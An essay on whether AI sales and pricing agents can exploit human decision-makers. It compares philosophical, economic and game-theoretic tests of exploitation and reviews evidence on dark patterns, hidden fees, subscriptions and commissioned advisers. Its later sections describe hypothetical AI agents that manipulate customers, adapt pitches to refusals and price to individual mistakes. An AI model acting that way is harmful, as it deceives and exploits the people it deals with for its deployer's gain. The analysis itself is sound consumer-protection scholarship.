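# Whether AI agents can exploit human decision-makers, and how that differs from exploitation without AI

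## What counts as exploiting a decision-maker

An AI agent is software built on a machine-learning model that pursues a goal over several steps, by talking, recommending, pricing or buying. Some agents work for sellers by answering shoppers' questions, choosing which products to show, or setting prices. Others work for buyers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a study of markets in which software shops for people, treats the shopping agent as the consumer's delegate and notes that large technology firms already deploy such agents at scale. An agent's deployer is the person or firm that puts it to work and sets its instructions. The deployer's interests may differ from those of the person the agent is talking to.

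Sellers, advisers and fraudsters profited from other people's errors long before AI agents existed, so the dispute is over what the agents change. Some writers think they create a new kind of harm, while others think they make the old harm cheaper to inflict. Still others think the danger is exaggerated, or expect consumers' own AI tools to offset it. These writers disagree partly because philosophers, economists and game theorists use the word "exploit" in different senses.

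### Biases and limited attention

A cognitive bias is a systematic and predictable departure from the choice a person would make on reflection. Four of them matter especially in selling:

- Defaults: people tend to keep whatever option comes preselected.
- Anchoring: the first number people see pulls their later judgements of price towards it.
- Scarcity: people want a thing more when it seems to be running out.
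- Present bias: people give too much weight to today, and put off costs and chores they meant to deal with soon.

Sellers can profit from a bias because it is predictable. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that if people all erred in different ways, their decisions might still look rational on average. A seller can design a price or a web page to exploit an error only if many customers make the same one.

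Limited attention means that people can examine only some of the options, prices and terms before them. It differs from ignorance because people may not use information that is in plain view. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) cites experiments with index funds in which making the fees easier to find did not always lead people to choose the cheapest fund. In a field experiment, payday borrowers did change their behaviour after seeing their accumulated fees in a form that was easier to interpret.

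### Five kinds of influence in one shop

Suppose a shopper wants a laptop for email and writing. The shop stocks one at $600, on which it makes $60, and a faster one at $900, on which it makes $200, so it would rather sell the faster one. *Steering* means moving a person's choice toward an option the influencer prefers, whether or not this harms the person. The shop has several ways to steer the shopper, and just putting the $900 laptop at eye level may be enough.

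A sales assistant who wants a shopper to choose a faster $900 laptop over a $600 one might use *persuasion*, and point out that the $900 machine's battery lasts twice as long. The shopper can weigh that reason and reject it. It would be *deception* to tell her that the $600 model has sold out when there are ten in the stockroom. It would be *manipulation* to show her a $2,400 machine that almost nobody buys before showing her the other two. The assistant has said nothing false, but $900 now seems modest, even though she has learned nothing about whether the faster laptop suits her.

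*Exploitation* depends on the result as well as the method. Suppose the extra speed is worth $50 to this shopper, but she pays $300 for it because the shop walked her past the $2,400 machine. The shop has then gained from a predictable mistake at her expense. If she edits video at weekends and the speed is worth $500 to her, walking her past that machine is still manipulative, but it is hard to say that the shop has exploited her.

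What counts as manipulation is much disputed. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a well-known version of the first, which equates manipulation with hidden influence. Their definition fits the $2,400 laptop but not nagging or guilt trips, which are obvious to the target. A looser definition, influence that gets round a person's judgement, often without their noticing, covers most cases that arise in shops. Under this definition, the lie about the stockroom is closely related to manipulation.

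A shop has to put something at eye level, but that alone does not rule out manipulation in choosing what goes there. Shops could argue otherwise, and defenders of "nudges" (subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices) make a similar argument. The encyclopedia entry counters it with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The example does not settle which deliberate placements are manipulative, and philosophers have reached no consensus on that question.

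### The philosophers' test: unfair advantage

Moral philosophers mostly ask whether A takes unfair advantage of B, which can happen even when B consents and benefits. The standard example in *Exploitation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She would rather have the water than the money, so she gains from the sale, but less than she would at a fair price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to this kind of exploitation, in which both sides benefit.

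It is hard to say what makes the price unfair. Wertheimer defines the fair price as the one the water would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, with neither side under undue pressure or short of information. An unequal split of the gains would be the wrong test. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, the sale creates roughly $1 million of benefit and 99.9% of it goes to her, so that test would make her the exploiter.

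John Locke had proposed something similar in 1661. He thought a merchant may charge the going rate for corn in a town close to famine, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. His distinction between a price that everyone in a market faces and a price based on one person's need applies directly to software that sets prices for individuals.

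Critics object that pressure and ignorance are not always unfair. Someone who left her lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich, and universities charge students for knowledge the students lack. There is also a puzzle about blame. A man who stays at home after a hurricane attracts none. If he drives in with generators and sells them at inflated prices he attracts plenty, although his buyers prefer an expensive generator to no generator. How can the second be worse? Most theorists of exploitation doubt that the argument clears him, but it does force them to say what he did wrong when nobody is worse off than if he had stayed away. (Whether A must also know or intend that the gain is unfair is a further dispute.)

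### The economists' test: profit from a mistake

Economists who study consumer markets mostly leave fairness out and look for a gap between two choices. Let *c* be the option B actually chooses, and *r* the option B would choose if informed and attentive. Write *U* for B's wellbeing in dollars, as B would judge it on reflection, and π for A's profit. Then:

- B's loss is *x* = *U*(*r*) − *U*(*c*).
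- A's gain is *g* = π(*c*) − π(*r*).

A exploits B when B's mistake causes B a loss (*x*) and gives A a gain (*g*), so that both numbers are positive. The laptop buyer pays $300 for speed worth $50 to her, so *x* is $250. The shop makes $200 instead of $60, so *g* is $140. The shop gains $110 less than the buyer loses because the faster machine costs $160 more to supply but is worth only $50 more to her.

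*The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) builds a model on this gap. Naive consumers do not foresee their own mistake and lose an amount *x*, which the paper calls the depth of exploitation. Sophisticated consumers foresee the mistake and avoid the loss. The seller's extra profit on each naive consumer is *x* − *L*(*x*), where *L*(*x*) is the least waste the seller must cause to bring about a loss of *x*. Anyone can become sophisticated by spending effort, time or money on advice, and people do so when what they spend is worth less to them than *x*. The reach of exploitation is the share of consumers who remain exposed, 1 − *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the share who become sophisticated. The seller chooses *x* to maximise reach times extra profit, [1 − *F*(*x*)] × [*x* − *L*(*x*)].

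Suppose a firm gives 1,000 people a free month of an app and then bills them $10 a month until they cancel. If 300 of them never open the app again but forget to cancel for four months, each loses $40. The depth is that $40 loss, and the reach is the 30% of users who incur it. If an idle account costs the firm nothing to keep, the firm gains the full $12,000 that these users lose, so the waste is zero.

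If the firm raises the fee to $15, the depth rises to $60. But if the higher fee prompts half of the 300 forgetful people to set a reminder, the firm collects only $9,000. In Balzer and Young's model, the risk of making people more attentive keeps a monopolist from exploiting them more deeply than it would if their naivety were fixed. It often leads the monopolist to exploit them less deeply, but never eliminates exploitation.

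A firm might answer that it printed the $10 charge on the sign-up page. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, have often met this reaction, and reply that whether buyers understand a disclosed price is an empirical question. They describe an "additional price" that naive buyers ignore when choosing but still pay, because they may misread the contract, mispredict their own behaviour, or misjudge the odds of something. The forgetful 300 made the second kind of mistake, since they read the contract correctly but mispredicted what they would do.

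*Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) observes that trials of 30 or 60 days are standard for music services, although a few days are probably enough to judge one. This suggests that firms use trials partly to let people learn about the service and partly to profit from their inattention.

The economists' test is hard to apply because nobody observes *r*. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found indirect evidence of it. When a bank replaces a payment card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details, and so has to decide again whether to keep paying. Across ten American subscription services, cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. Fitting a model of inattention to the data, they estimated that subscribers make an active choice in only about 18% of months without a card replacement. They also estimated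 that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average, with a range from 14% to over 200%, compared with what it would be if subscribers were fully attentive. The hassle of cancelling could produce a similar pattern. Einav and colleagues think inattention is the bigger factor, but they call their evidence for that circumstantial.

Their estimates also take the pool of subscribers as given. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered more than a million readers of a European newspaper contracts that either renewed or ended automatically. Auto-renewal cut take-up by 35%. Many readers were slow to cancel, but most had expected this and allowed for it. So some of the 300 people in the free trial may have known they might forget to cancel and thought the risk worth taking. Counting all 300 as exploited assumes that none of them made this choice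 knowingly.

### The game theorists' test: predictable play

Game theorists use "exploit" without implying wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this sense aside in one sentence, noting that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. It deserves more attention here because it can be used to measure how much an opponent can gain from a weakness.

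An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing course alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with a dollar passing from loser to winner each round, both players choose each move a third of the time, and on average neither wins anything. Suppose B departs from this, and plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A can respond by always playing paper. Paper beats rock in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, so A's average winnings are

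½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25.

If A always plays paper, B loses an average of 25 cents a round. Always playing rock would earn A nothing on average, and always playing scissors would lose A 25 cents a round, so paper is A's best reply. In general, B's exploitability is the most A can earn on average against B's actual play, minus what A would earn at equilibrium.

A only needs to predict what B will do, and doesn't need to explain why B likes rock. But collecting the 25 cents is risky. A player who sticks to the even mix can't lose on average, but also gains nothing from B's habit. To profit, A has to become predictable too, and if B notices and switches to scissors, A loses every round. The firm that raised its trial fee to $15 had the same problem, since its customers could also respond.

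### Where the tests disagree

The free trial can count as exploitation under all three tests, at least if the 300 did not expect the charge and the firm knew they would not. The tests give different results in other cases.

A bargain can be fair even when it depends on a bias. Suppose the shop's website preselects the $600 laptop, and a shopper who would otherwise have bought the same model at the same price elsewhere leaves the box ticked. The shop makes $60 because of the default effect, which a game theorist would count as a gain from predictable play. But *c* and *r* are the same laptop at the same price, so *x* is zero and an economist finds no exploitation. A philosopher would not find the price unfair, though she might still object to the method.

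The desert hiker is the opposite case. She makes no mistake, because she would still pay the $1,000 if she were informed and attentive. The economists' loss is zero again, and the seller is not responding to any error of hers. But if a competitive market would have priced the water at $2, she has paid $998 too much. A search for biases alone would miss an AI agent that worked out which customers were desperate and charged them more.

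Sophisticated buyers in Balzer and Young's model are a milder example of this. The monopolist charges them exactly what the product is worth to them, so they gain nothing from the purchase, yet they are not exploited under the model's definition. Wertheimer's competitive price would presumably be lower than the price they pay.

A buyer can be exploited and still be happy with her purchase. Say a shop lists a $900 laptop before a $600 one, and she buys the first and is delighted with it a month later. The shop steered her, but whether it exploited her depends on what she would have chosen if both laptops had been properly explained. If she needs the $900 laptop to edit video, she has lost nothing. If she is delighted only because she never learned that the $600 one would do, she has a real financial loss that a satisfaction survey would not detect. Even a buyer with no loss may have a complaint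 about the method, since most philosophers accept that manipulation can wrong a person it benefits.

A workable definition takes something from both the philosophers and the economists. Exploitation is gaining from a person's predictable mistake or weakness in a way that leaves them worse off than a fair or informed choice would. "Weakness" lets the hiker in, and "worse off" keeps the contented video editor out. The game theorists' number remains useful as a measure of how much a predictable person stands to lose. (Statutes draw their own lines, in different places.)

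### What a comparison with AI needs

Suppose an AI agent on the shop's website sells the $900 laptop to 40 of every 100 visitors. That figure means little without a comparison condition, the baseline against which researchers measure the AI's effect. The baseline could be no influence at all, a static page, an older interface, or a human. If a plain product list sells the laptop to 38 visitors in 100 and a human assistant sells it to 45, the agent steers visitors slightly more than the list does and less than the human does. The newspaper experiment had a clean comparison of this sort. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experimental designs, it compared a promotional trial that renews automatically with one that cancels automatically.

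The 40 sales are also only a count of choices. A measure of harm has to put a value on *x*, for instance in dollars lost, or in the share of buyers who would reverse their purchase if both machines were explained to them. It should also cover the whole purchase, because adding up hidden charges alone can overstate what people lose. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that under the simplest conditions, competition protects naive buyers from their own mistakes, because firms that expect to earn money on a hidden charge cut the advertised price to attract customers.

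The last factor is the number of people reached. The free trial cost 300 people $40 each, or $12,000 in all. An agent that took 40 cents from each of three million people would collect $1.2 million, and hardly any of them would find it worth checking.

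## How sellers profited from bias and inattention before AI

When competition turns hidden charges into lower advertised prices, the customers who benefit may not be the ones who paid the charges. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) presents a well-known model of how this happens. The sellers in the model know nothing about any individual customer, so it is a useful baseline for asking what AI agents change.

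### A model of hidden add-on prices

Many products combine a base good, such as a printer or a hotel room, with an add-on, such as ink or parking. A firm can advertise the price of the base good and hide that of the add-on. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although the ink costs ten times as much as the printer over its life.

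The model has three stages:

1. Each firm sets a price for the base good and a price for the add-on, and decides whether to hide the add-on price. Revealing it is free.
2. Buyers choose a firm. Naive buyers compare base prices only, unless someone shows them the add-on price. Sophisticated buyers assume that a hidden price is a high one, and can take some trouble to avoid paying it.
3. Everyone who has not taken that trouble buys the add-on. Firms can't charge more than a certain ceiling for it, because customers would walk out or complain, or the law would stop them.

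Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply, the extras cost the hotel nothing, the ceiling on their price is $40, and half the guests are naive. A sophisticated guest can avoid the extras with $10 worth of trouble, for instance by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. A hotel that hides the $40 charge collects it from half its guests, which comes to $20 per guest on average. Hotels compete by cutting the room rate until that $20 only just covers their loss on the room:

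room rate = 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80.

A naive guest then pays $80 + $40 = $120. A sophisticated guest pays $80 and goes to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the $40 charge. The hotel takes in $100 per guest on average and makes no profit. In effect, each naive guest gives $20 to a sophisticated one, so customers can be exploited even in a market where profits are thin.

A rival may not be able to profit by exposing the trick, although the economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that firms would do so to win customers. Suppose a hotel called Transparent charges $100 with all extras free, which just covers its costs, and warns everyone about the $40 charge elsewhere. A naive guest who reads the warning becomes a sophisticated one. She can stay at her current hotel and avoid the extras for a total of $90, including the trouble of avoiding them, so she has no reason to switch. To win her, Transparent would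 have to charge less than $90 and lose more than $10 on every guest.

Her current hotel has no reason to warn her either, because it makes $20 on her while she is naive and would lose $20 on her once she was warned. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it holds even if advertising is free and every guest reads the ads.

Hotels keep the price of extras hidden only when doing so earns more than an open price. A hotel could openly charge $10, low enough for sophisticated guests to buy the extras too, but it would earn $10 per guest instead of the $20 it earns by hiding the price. If avoiding the extras took $25 of trouble, an open price of $25 would earn more than hiding. The hotels would then advertise a $75 room with $25 extras, and everyone would pay $100. In general, firms can keep the price hidden when the share of naive buyers times the ceiling price exceeds the dollar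 value of the trouble it takes to avoid the add-on. With $10 of trouble and a $40 ceiling, this holds if more than a quarter of guests are naive.

A naive guest's loss also depends on whether other guests are naive. If she alone learned about the charge, she would save $30. If everyone learned about it, the cheap rooms would disappear and all guests would pay $100. She would then save $20, and sophisticated guests would pay $10 more.

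### Whether every profitable weakness gets used

*Phishing for Phools* (2015), by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, argues much more broadly that if a human error can be exploited for profit, somebody will exploit it. The book uses "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher and not the target. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the idea to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had described people as machines prone to error, and economics as the study of equilibrium, in which somebody takes up any opportunity for profit. No particular seller has to be wicked, because if one passed up the opportunity, another would take it.

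Akerlof's example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They had built reputations for accuracy over most of a century. When finance grew more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business, while investors kept trusting the ratings. The agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities.

Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, objects that this makes phishing sound unavoidable. He argues that if people could not resist and phishers could multiply without limit, everyone's bank account would be empty by now. The objection is a fair response to the book's more sweeping lines, such as "The free-market system exploits our weaknesses automatically." It is weaker against the version of the claim Akerlof gave the IMF, which covers only weaknesses that are profitable to exploit. If a mistake is worth $4 to a seller and costs $5 to exploit, the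 buyer is safe. Akerlof and Shiller's argument is therefore a reason to expect more exploitation when it costs less, but it gives little indication of how much more, which has to be estimated from experiments.

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface designed to get users to do things they would not choose to do if they understood them. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested several on large samples of American adults. In their first experiment, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about privacy. They then read that they had a heightened concern about privacy and that the researchers had signed them up for a data-protection plan with a free trial followed by a monthly fee.

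One group saw a plain choice. A second group saw a mild dark pattern: the button for accepting carried the word "recommended", the alternative was "Other options", and anyone who clicked that had to choose a statement that they did not wish to protect their data. A third group went through the same screens, and if they still refused, up to three more screens of text with countdown timers. At the end came a prompt on which "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan. Strahilevitz (2022) gave these results in a talk of the same title:

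| | Plain choice | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Quit the survey | not given | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

According to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article on the research, participants believed their money was at stake, but nobody paid. The table therefore shows what participants chose, not money they lost, and some who accepted the plan may have wanted it.

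A second experiment, with 3,777 people, came closer to measuring mistakes. Half of them had to answer a trick question, which asked whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan, so "yes" meant accepting it. A third of this group said yes, and about half of those, or one in six of everyone asked the trick question, didn't know they had accepted.

The researchers also varied the monthly fee. At $8.99, 19.8% of people accepted, and at $38.99, 17.3% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first month was free, and about three-quarters of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it, which makes this result less surprising. Strahilevitz thinks that figure probably overstates how many would have cancelled.

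He also reports that less educated people were more vulnerable. Among people with no education beyond high school, acceptance rose from 7.2% with a plain choice to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among graduates, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. Acceptance rose more in the less educated group, but graduates still accepted more often.

### Fees at the checkout

The best evidence from a real market comes from StubHub, a ticket resale website. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment that the company ran on several million people in August 2015. The site had shown prices with all fees included for over a year. For about ten days, a random half of its American visitors saw prices without the fees of roughly 15% until checkout.

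Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more in total than those who saw them upfront. They were 14% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent about 5% more. A buyer willing to pay $100 in total might pick an $87 ticket if the site included the fee from the start. With late fees, she picks the $100 ticket, sees a $15 charge at checkout, and often pays it instead of starting again. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to people choosing more expensive tickets.

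Many visitors reacted when the fee appeared, and the late-fee group was 45% less likely to complete a purchase from the final page. But so many more of them had reached that page that sales still rose. Blake and colleagues contrast their result with a study of more than 34,000 customers of a large German cinema, which held back a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More customers started to buy, more gave up at the end, and total demand did not change.

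Sophisticated buyers could avoid the hotel extras, but they could only allow for StubHub's fee in advance. The 21% is extra revenue for the site, not a measure of buyers' losses, because many buyers got better seats for the money.

### Forgotten subscriptions

Some subscription services depend on customers' forgetfulness far more than others. Einav and colleagues estimate that customers of one service stay for 14.2 months on average, but would stay for only 3.9 if they were fully attentive. For another service with the same kind of contract, the figures are 23.8 months and 20.4.

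If the cause is the hassle of cancelling and not inattention, the average effect on revenue rises from 87% to 120%. Either way, Einav and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple remedy, making subscribers choose afresh every six months, would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue. They also cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

### Advisers on commission

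AI agents hold conversations, so human salespeople are at least as important a comparison as web pages, and human advisers have a poor record.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors posing as clients with different portfolios to financial advisers. The advisers were in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012). Some auditors posed as clients who chased recent high returns, a mistake that benefits advisers who earn money when clients trade. Others posed as clients with cheap index funds, which earn advisers very little. The advisers did not correct their clients' biases, and often reinforced those that earned them money. They pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios.

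ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), from a behavioural-science group that worked on the audit, gives an idea of what such conflicts of interest cost. Drawing on other research, it puts the cost to Americans at $17 billion a year, with clients' returns about one percentage point lower. On savings of $100,000, that is $1,000 a year.

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) found in field experiments that life insurance agents in India overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies that paid them high commissions. These policies were "strictly dominated", meaning that the customer could have had something better at no extra cost. The agents also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about what to buy. Only 9% of agents gave suitable advice, according to the trade publication Cafemutual (*Competition, commission disclosure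 improve quality of advice*, 2013).

It also reports that agents gave better advice when they faced competition, so the curse of debiasing does not always hold when a person does the selling. Disclosure was a less reliable way to improve advice. Anagol and colleagues found that when a new rule made agents reveal their commission on one product, the agents recommended other high-commission products that the rule did not cover. Honest advisers may also struggle to stay in business. In a statement published by Democrats on the US House oversight committee, Schoar warned that less scrupulous rivals could lure poorly informed clients away with exaggerated claims.

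These audits recorded what advisers recommended, not what real clients went on to do. Still, given their results, "no worse than a human adviser" is a fairly low standard for an AI agent, which could meet it while recommending bad products most of the time.

### What held sellers back

Before AI, a seller had to choose between reaching many people and responding to each of them. The Indian insurance agents could find out what a customer believed and fit the pitch to it, but each pitch took up an agent's time. If an hour of selling costs a firm $60, it will not spend the hour on a mistake worth $15. StubHub's checkout page could reach millions of people at almost no cost per head, but it could not ask any of them what they wanted or answer their doubts. (There were systems in between, such as social-media feeds that rank posts by what each user is likely to click on.)

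Using one design for everyone also cost sellers money. The hotels in the model lose $20 on every sophisticated guest and would turn these guests away if they could recognise them. A single hotel that learned to do so would earn $20 on each naive guest, at least until its rivals reacted. But if every hotel could tell the two groups apart, they would compete for naive guests separately. With only naive guests, the formula gives a room rate of $60, so these guests would pay $100 including the $40 extras, instead of $120. Better information about customers can therefore help or hurt naive customers, depending on how many sellers have it and how hard they compete.

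Dark patterns on a public web page are also fairly easy to find. Strahilevitz points to two teams that had documented by 2020 how common they were in America and Europe. He proposes a symmetry rule that a regulator could check by looking at the screens. A firm that asks "Are you sure?" when people decline would also have to ask when they accept. Private conversations are much harder to inspect. To find out what financial advisers told their clients, Mullainathan and colleagues had to send in people with invented portfolios.

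Reputation protected buyers mainly from crude methods. The aggressive dark patterns made people angry and led one in nine to quit the survey. The mild ones more than doubled acceptance with almost no extra anger, and in the second experiment, hiding the price in small print improved people's moods. StubHub's buyers also didn't seem to hold the late fees against it. Buyers shown the fees late during the experiment were about 3% less likely to stop using the site over the following year than buyers shown them upfront, although they may simply have learned that the site was reliable.

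Buyers do learn, but slowly. Showing fees late in the purchase raised spending by about 15% among people who had visited StubHub at least ten times, compared with nearly 22% among new visitors. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they have held an account. They suggest that buyers gradually learn about each hidden fee and the fee then falls. Meanwhile, new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

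Firms were learning too, and they had better tools. Strahilevitz describes outside researchers as trying to catch up with companies' own social scientists, who run A/B tests (trials that show different versions of a page to random groups of users). StubHub's experiment was one such test, and when it ended, the company switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase.

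## The view that AI makes exploitation different in kind

StubHub had to choose one checkout page for all visitors, although some might have spent more on the other. Writers who think AI creates a new kind of harm describe a seller that can tailor its offer to each customer. It keeps a record of each one and changes the offer while she is still looking at it, where no outsider can watch. These writers claim that such a seller will find weaknesses that no human seller could.

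Much of this argument predates today's chatbots. The people who first made it wrote about "big data" and websites that software tailors to each visitor. AI agents fit their descriptions better than the systems of the time did, but much of what they wrote was prediction.

### Selling that is both personal and automatic

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that firms would exploit consumers' cognitive limits, and that competition would push them to do so. American regulators took little notice. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, suggests that this was partly because the damage was small, such as a shopper paying a little extra or buying something on impulse. He expected the damage to grow because people increasingly deal with sellers through a device that somebody else designed. The seller can record what a shopper does on it, including what she almost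 bought, and controls how everything looks. It can also choose when to approach her, whereas a shop has to wait for her to walk in. In one of Calo's examples, a man trying not to snack gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when he is least likely to resist.

Psychologists usually look for a bias by guessing at one and running an experiment, and in decades of work they had documented several dozen. Calo describes how a firm could instead start with records of millions of past transactions. It would model how each customer normally behaves and pick out the occasions when a customer did something unusual that made the firm money. It would then look for what those occasions had in common, such as the time of day or the colour of the page, and wait for the same conditions to return. Calo calls this the "mass production of bias". Nobody at the firm needs to know why it works. In his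 invented example, if people turn out to pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the firm can charge more then.

An unusual purchase isn't necessarily a mistake, though. A customer who spends twice her normal amount one evening may have been tired, or buying a wedding present. Calo concedes that modelling the rational choice for each person is probably infeasible. In terms of the economists' test, the firm can see its own gain, *g*, but not her loss, *x*. It will find profitable moments, an unknown share of which will be moments of weakness.

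Calo also describes "persuasion profiling", a technique that Maurits Kaptein and his colleagues developed. It picks the argument likely to persuade a person, whereas ordinary targeted advertising picks the product they are likely to want. For example, an advertiser could describe the same toothpaste as a best seller to people who tend to follow the crowd, and warn that supplies are limited to people who tend to worry about missing out.

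Calo thinks a seller could now reach everyone and still fit the pitch to each customer, and he calls this new combination "the systemization of the personal". He accepts that good salespeople have always sized up their customers, perhaps from a watch or a way of talking. But a salesperson can use only what a customer reveals in front of her, and she can't redesign the shop for him. Mass advertising reached millions of people, but it relied on what was true of people in general.

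He is more careful than some who cite him. He says the combination "may prove different enough" for regulators or courts to want limits, and he would apply them only where the firm's interests clearly diverge from the consumer's. A website that enlarges its text for a visitor with poor eyesight is also personal and automatic, but visitors don't need protection from it.

### Influence that adapts to a refusal

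Calo's doughnut shop example is about choosing when to influence someone. Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, is more concerned with what happens when the first attempt fails. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), she compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both leave the driver free to do as he likes. The speed hump treats every vehicle alike, so it slows ambulances too. If the driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the software works out a new route from his current location and suggests that instead.

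Yeung calls this kind of influence a "hypernudge" and describes three feedback loops behind it. The driver's options change as his behavior changes. The company receives records of what he does, which it can store and use elsewhere. His options also change in response to what everyone else does. She adds that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people.

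If a shopper ignores the $2,400 laptop, the shop has no other way to influence her, but a hypernudge would use her lack of interest to choose what she sees next. An AI agent in conversation fits this description more closely than any website, because a customer who explains why she is refusing tells it which objection to answer next.

Yeung's Google Maps example shows how adaptation works but not how it causes harm, since the software mostly serves the driver's goals. Her search engine example shows the harm. Users rarely look beyond the first page or two of results, and Google benefits from sending them towards its own services. So adaptation becomes dangerous when the company's interests differ from the user's, which is the same condition that Calo sets.

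### Influence that nobody else can see

Money is not the main concern for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose definition of manipulation as hidden influence came up earlier. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, apply it to the internet. Online manipulation, they say, is the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how she decides. It can cost her money, but they think the deeper harm is to her autonomy. A companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a report by journalists that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". (Facebook denied offering tools that target people by their emotional state.)

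On this account, even the video editor who was glad of her $900 laptop has a complaint if the shop used a decoy on her, and a more serious one if it chose the decoy using a file on her habits. Other people can see a decoy in a shop, so another customer or a journalist may notice that nobody ever buys the $2,400 machine. When software assembles an offer for one person, nobody else sees it, so no other customer can notice the decoy.

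This part of the case concerns secrecy, so it would hold even if personal targeting worked no better than generic targeting. But secrecy and personalisation (fitting an offer, price or message to data about one individual) can occur separately. An undisclosed advertisement inside a chat, for example, could be identical for every user. Private selling is also not new, since financial advisers have long met clients behind closed doors, but software makes such privacy normal for purchases that used to happen in public.

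### Charging people for their mistakes

In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, the law professor Oren Bar-Gill (2019) makes the argument more precise. A seller that faces little competition would like to charge each buyer just under the most she is willing to pay. Bar-Gill points out that this maximum reflects her mistakes, not only her preferences and budget, as economists usually assume. For example, two people might each visit a health club once a month and get the same benefit from it. If one of them knows this but the other believes he will go every week, the second will pay far more for the same membership. Software that estimates what he will pay will produce a figure that reflects his mistake as well as his tastes.

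Suppose a seller can work out what each of three buyers thinks a product is worth, and charges each of them 90% of that.

| Buyer | Real value to the buyer | What the buyer thinks it is worth | Price | Buyer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | $100 | $100 | $90 | +$10 |
| Lukewarm | $60 | $60 | $54 | +$6 |
| Mistaken | $60 | $100 | $90 | −$30 |

The keen buyer and the lukewarm one both come out ahead. Even if the seller charged them 100%, they would break even, so pricing to preferences can take away a buyer's whole gain but never leaves her with a loss. The mistaken buyer thinks she has gained $10 but has lost $30. If the seller had to charge everyone $50, she would gain $10 despite her mistake. A single price can therefore protect people who are wrong about a product, but it doesn't always, since at a single price of $90 she would still lose $30.

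Mistakes also weaken the usual economic defence of personal prices, which is that they let a seller serve buyers whom a single price would exclude. Suppose the product costs $30 to make and only the first two buyers exist. A seller restricted to one price would charge just under $100 and sell only to the keen buyer, earning about $70 instead of the $60 it would earn by selling to both at $60. The lukewarm buyer would go without something worth twice what it costs to make, whereas personal prices would let the seller sell to him too. But suppose the product costs $70 to make. The mistaken buyer pays $90 for something that gives her only $60 of use. The seller gains $20 and she loses $30, so the sale leaves them $10 worse off in total.

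In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill attributes willingness to pay to income, interest in the product, and misperceptions and biases. The seller doesn't have to know which of these makes a customer willing to pay a given price. A rich customer, an enthusiast and a person who has misread the contract may all appear in its data as people who will pay $90.

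The same software could help some customers and exploit others. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *Algorithmic Harm* that algorithms are likely to help consumers who have the information they need and no behavioural biases, but can seriously harm those who lack information, are unrealistically optimistic or focus on the short term.

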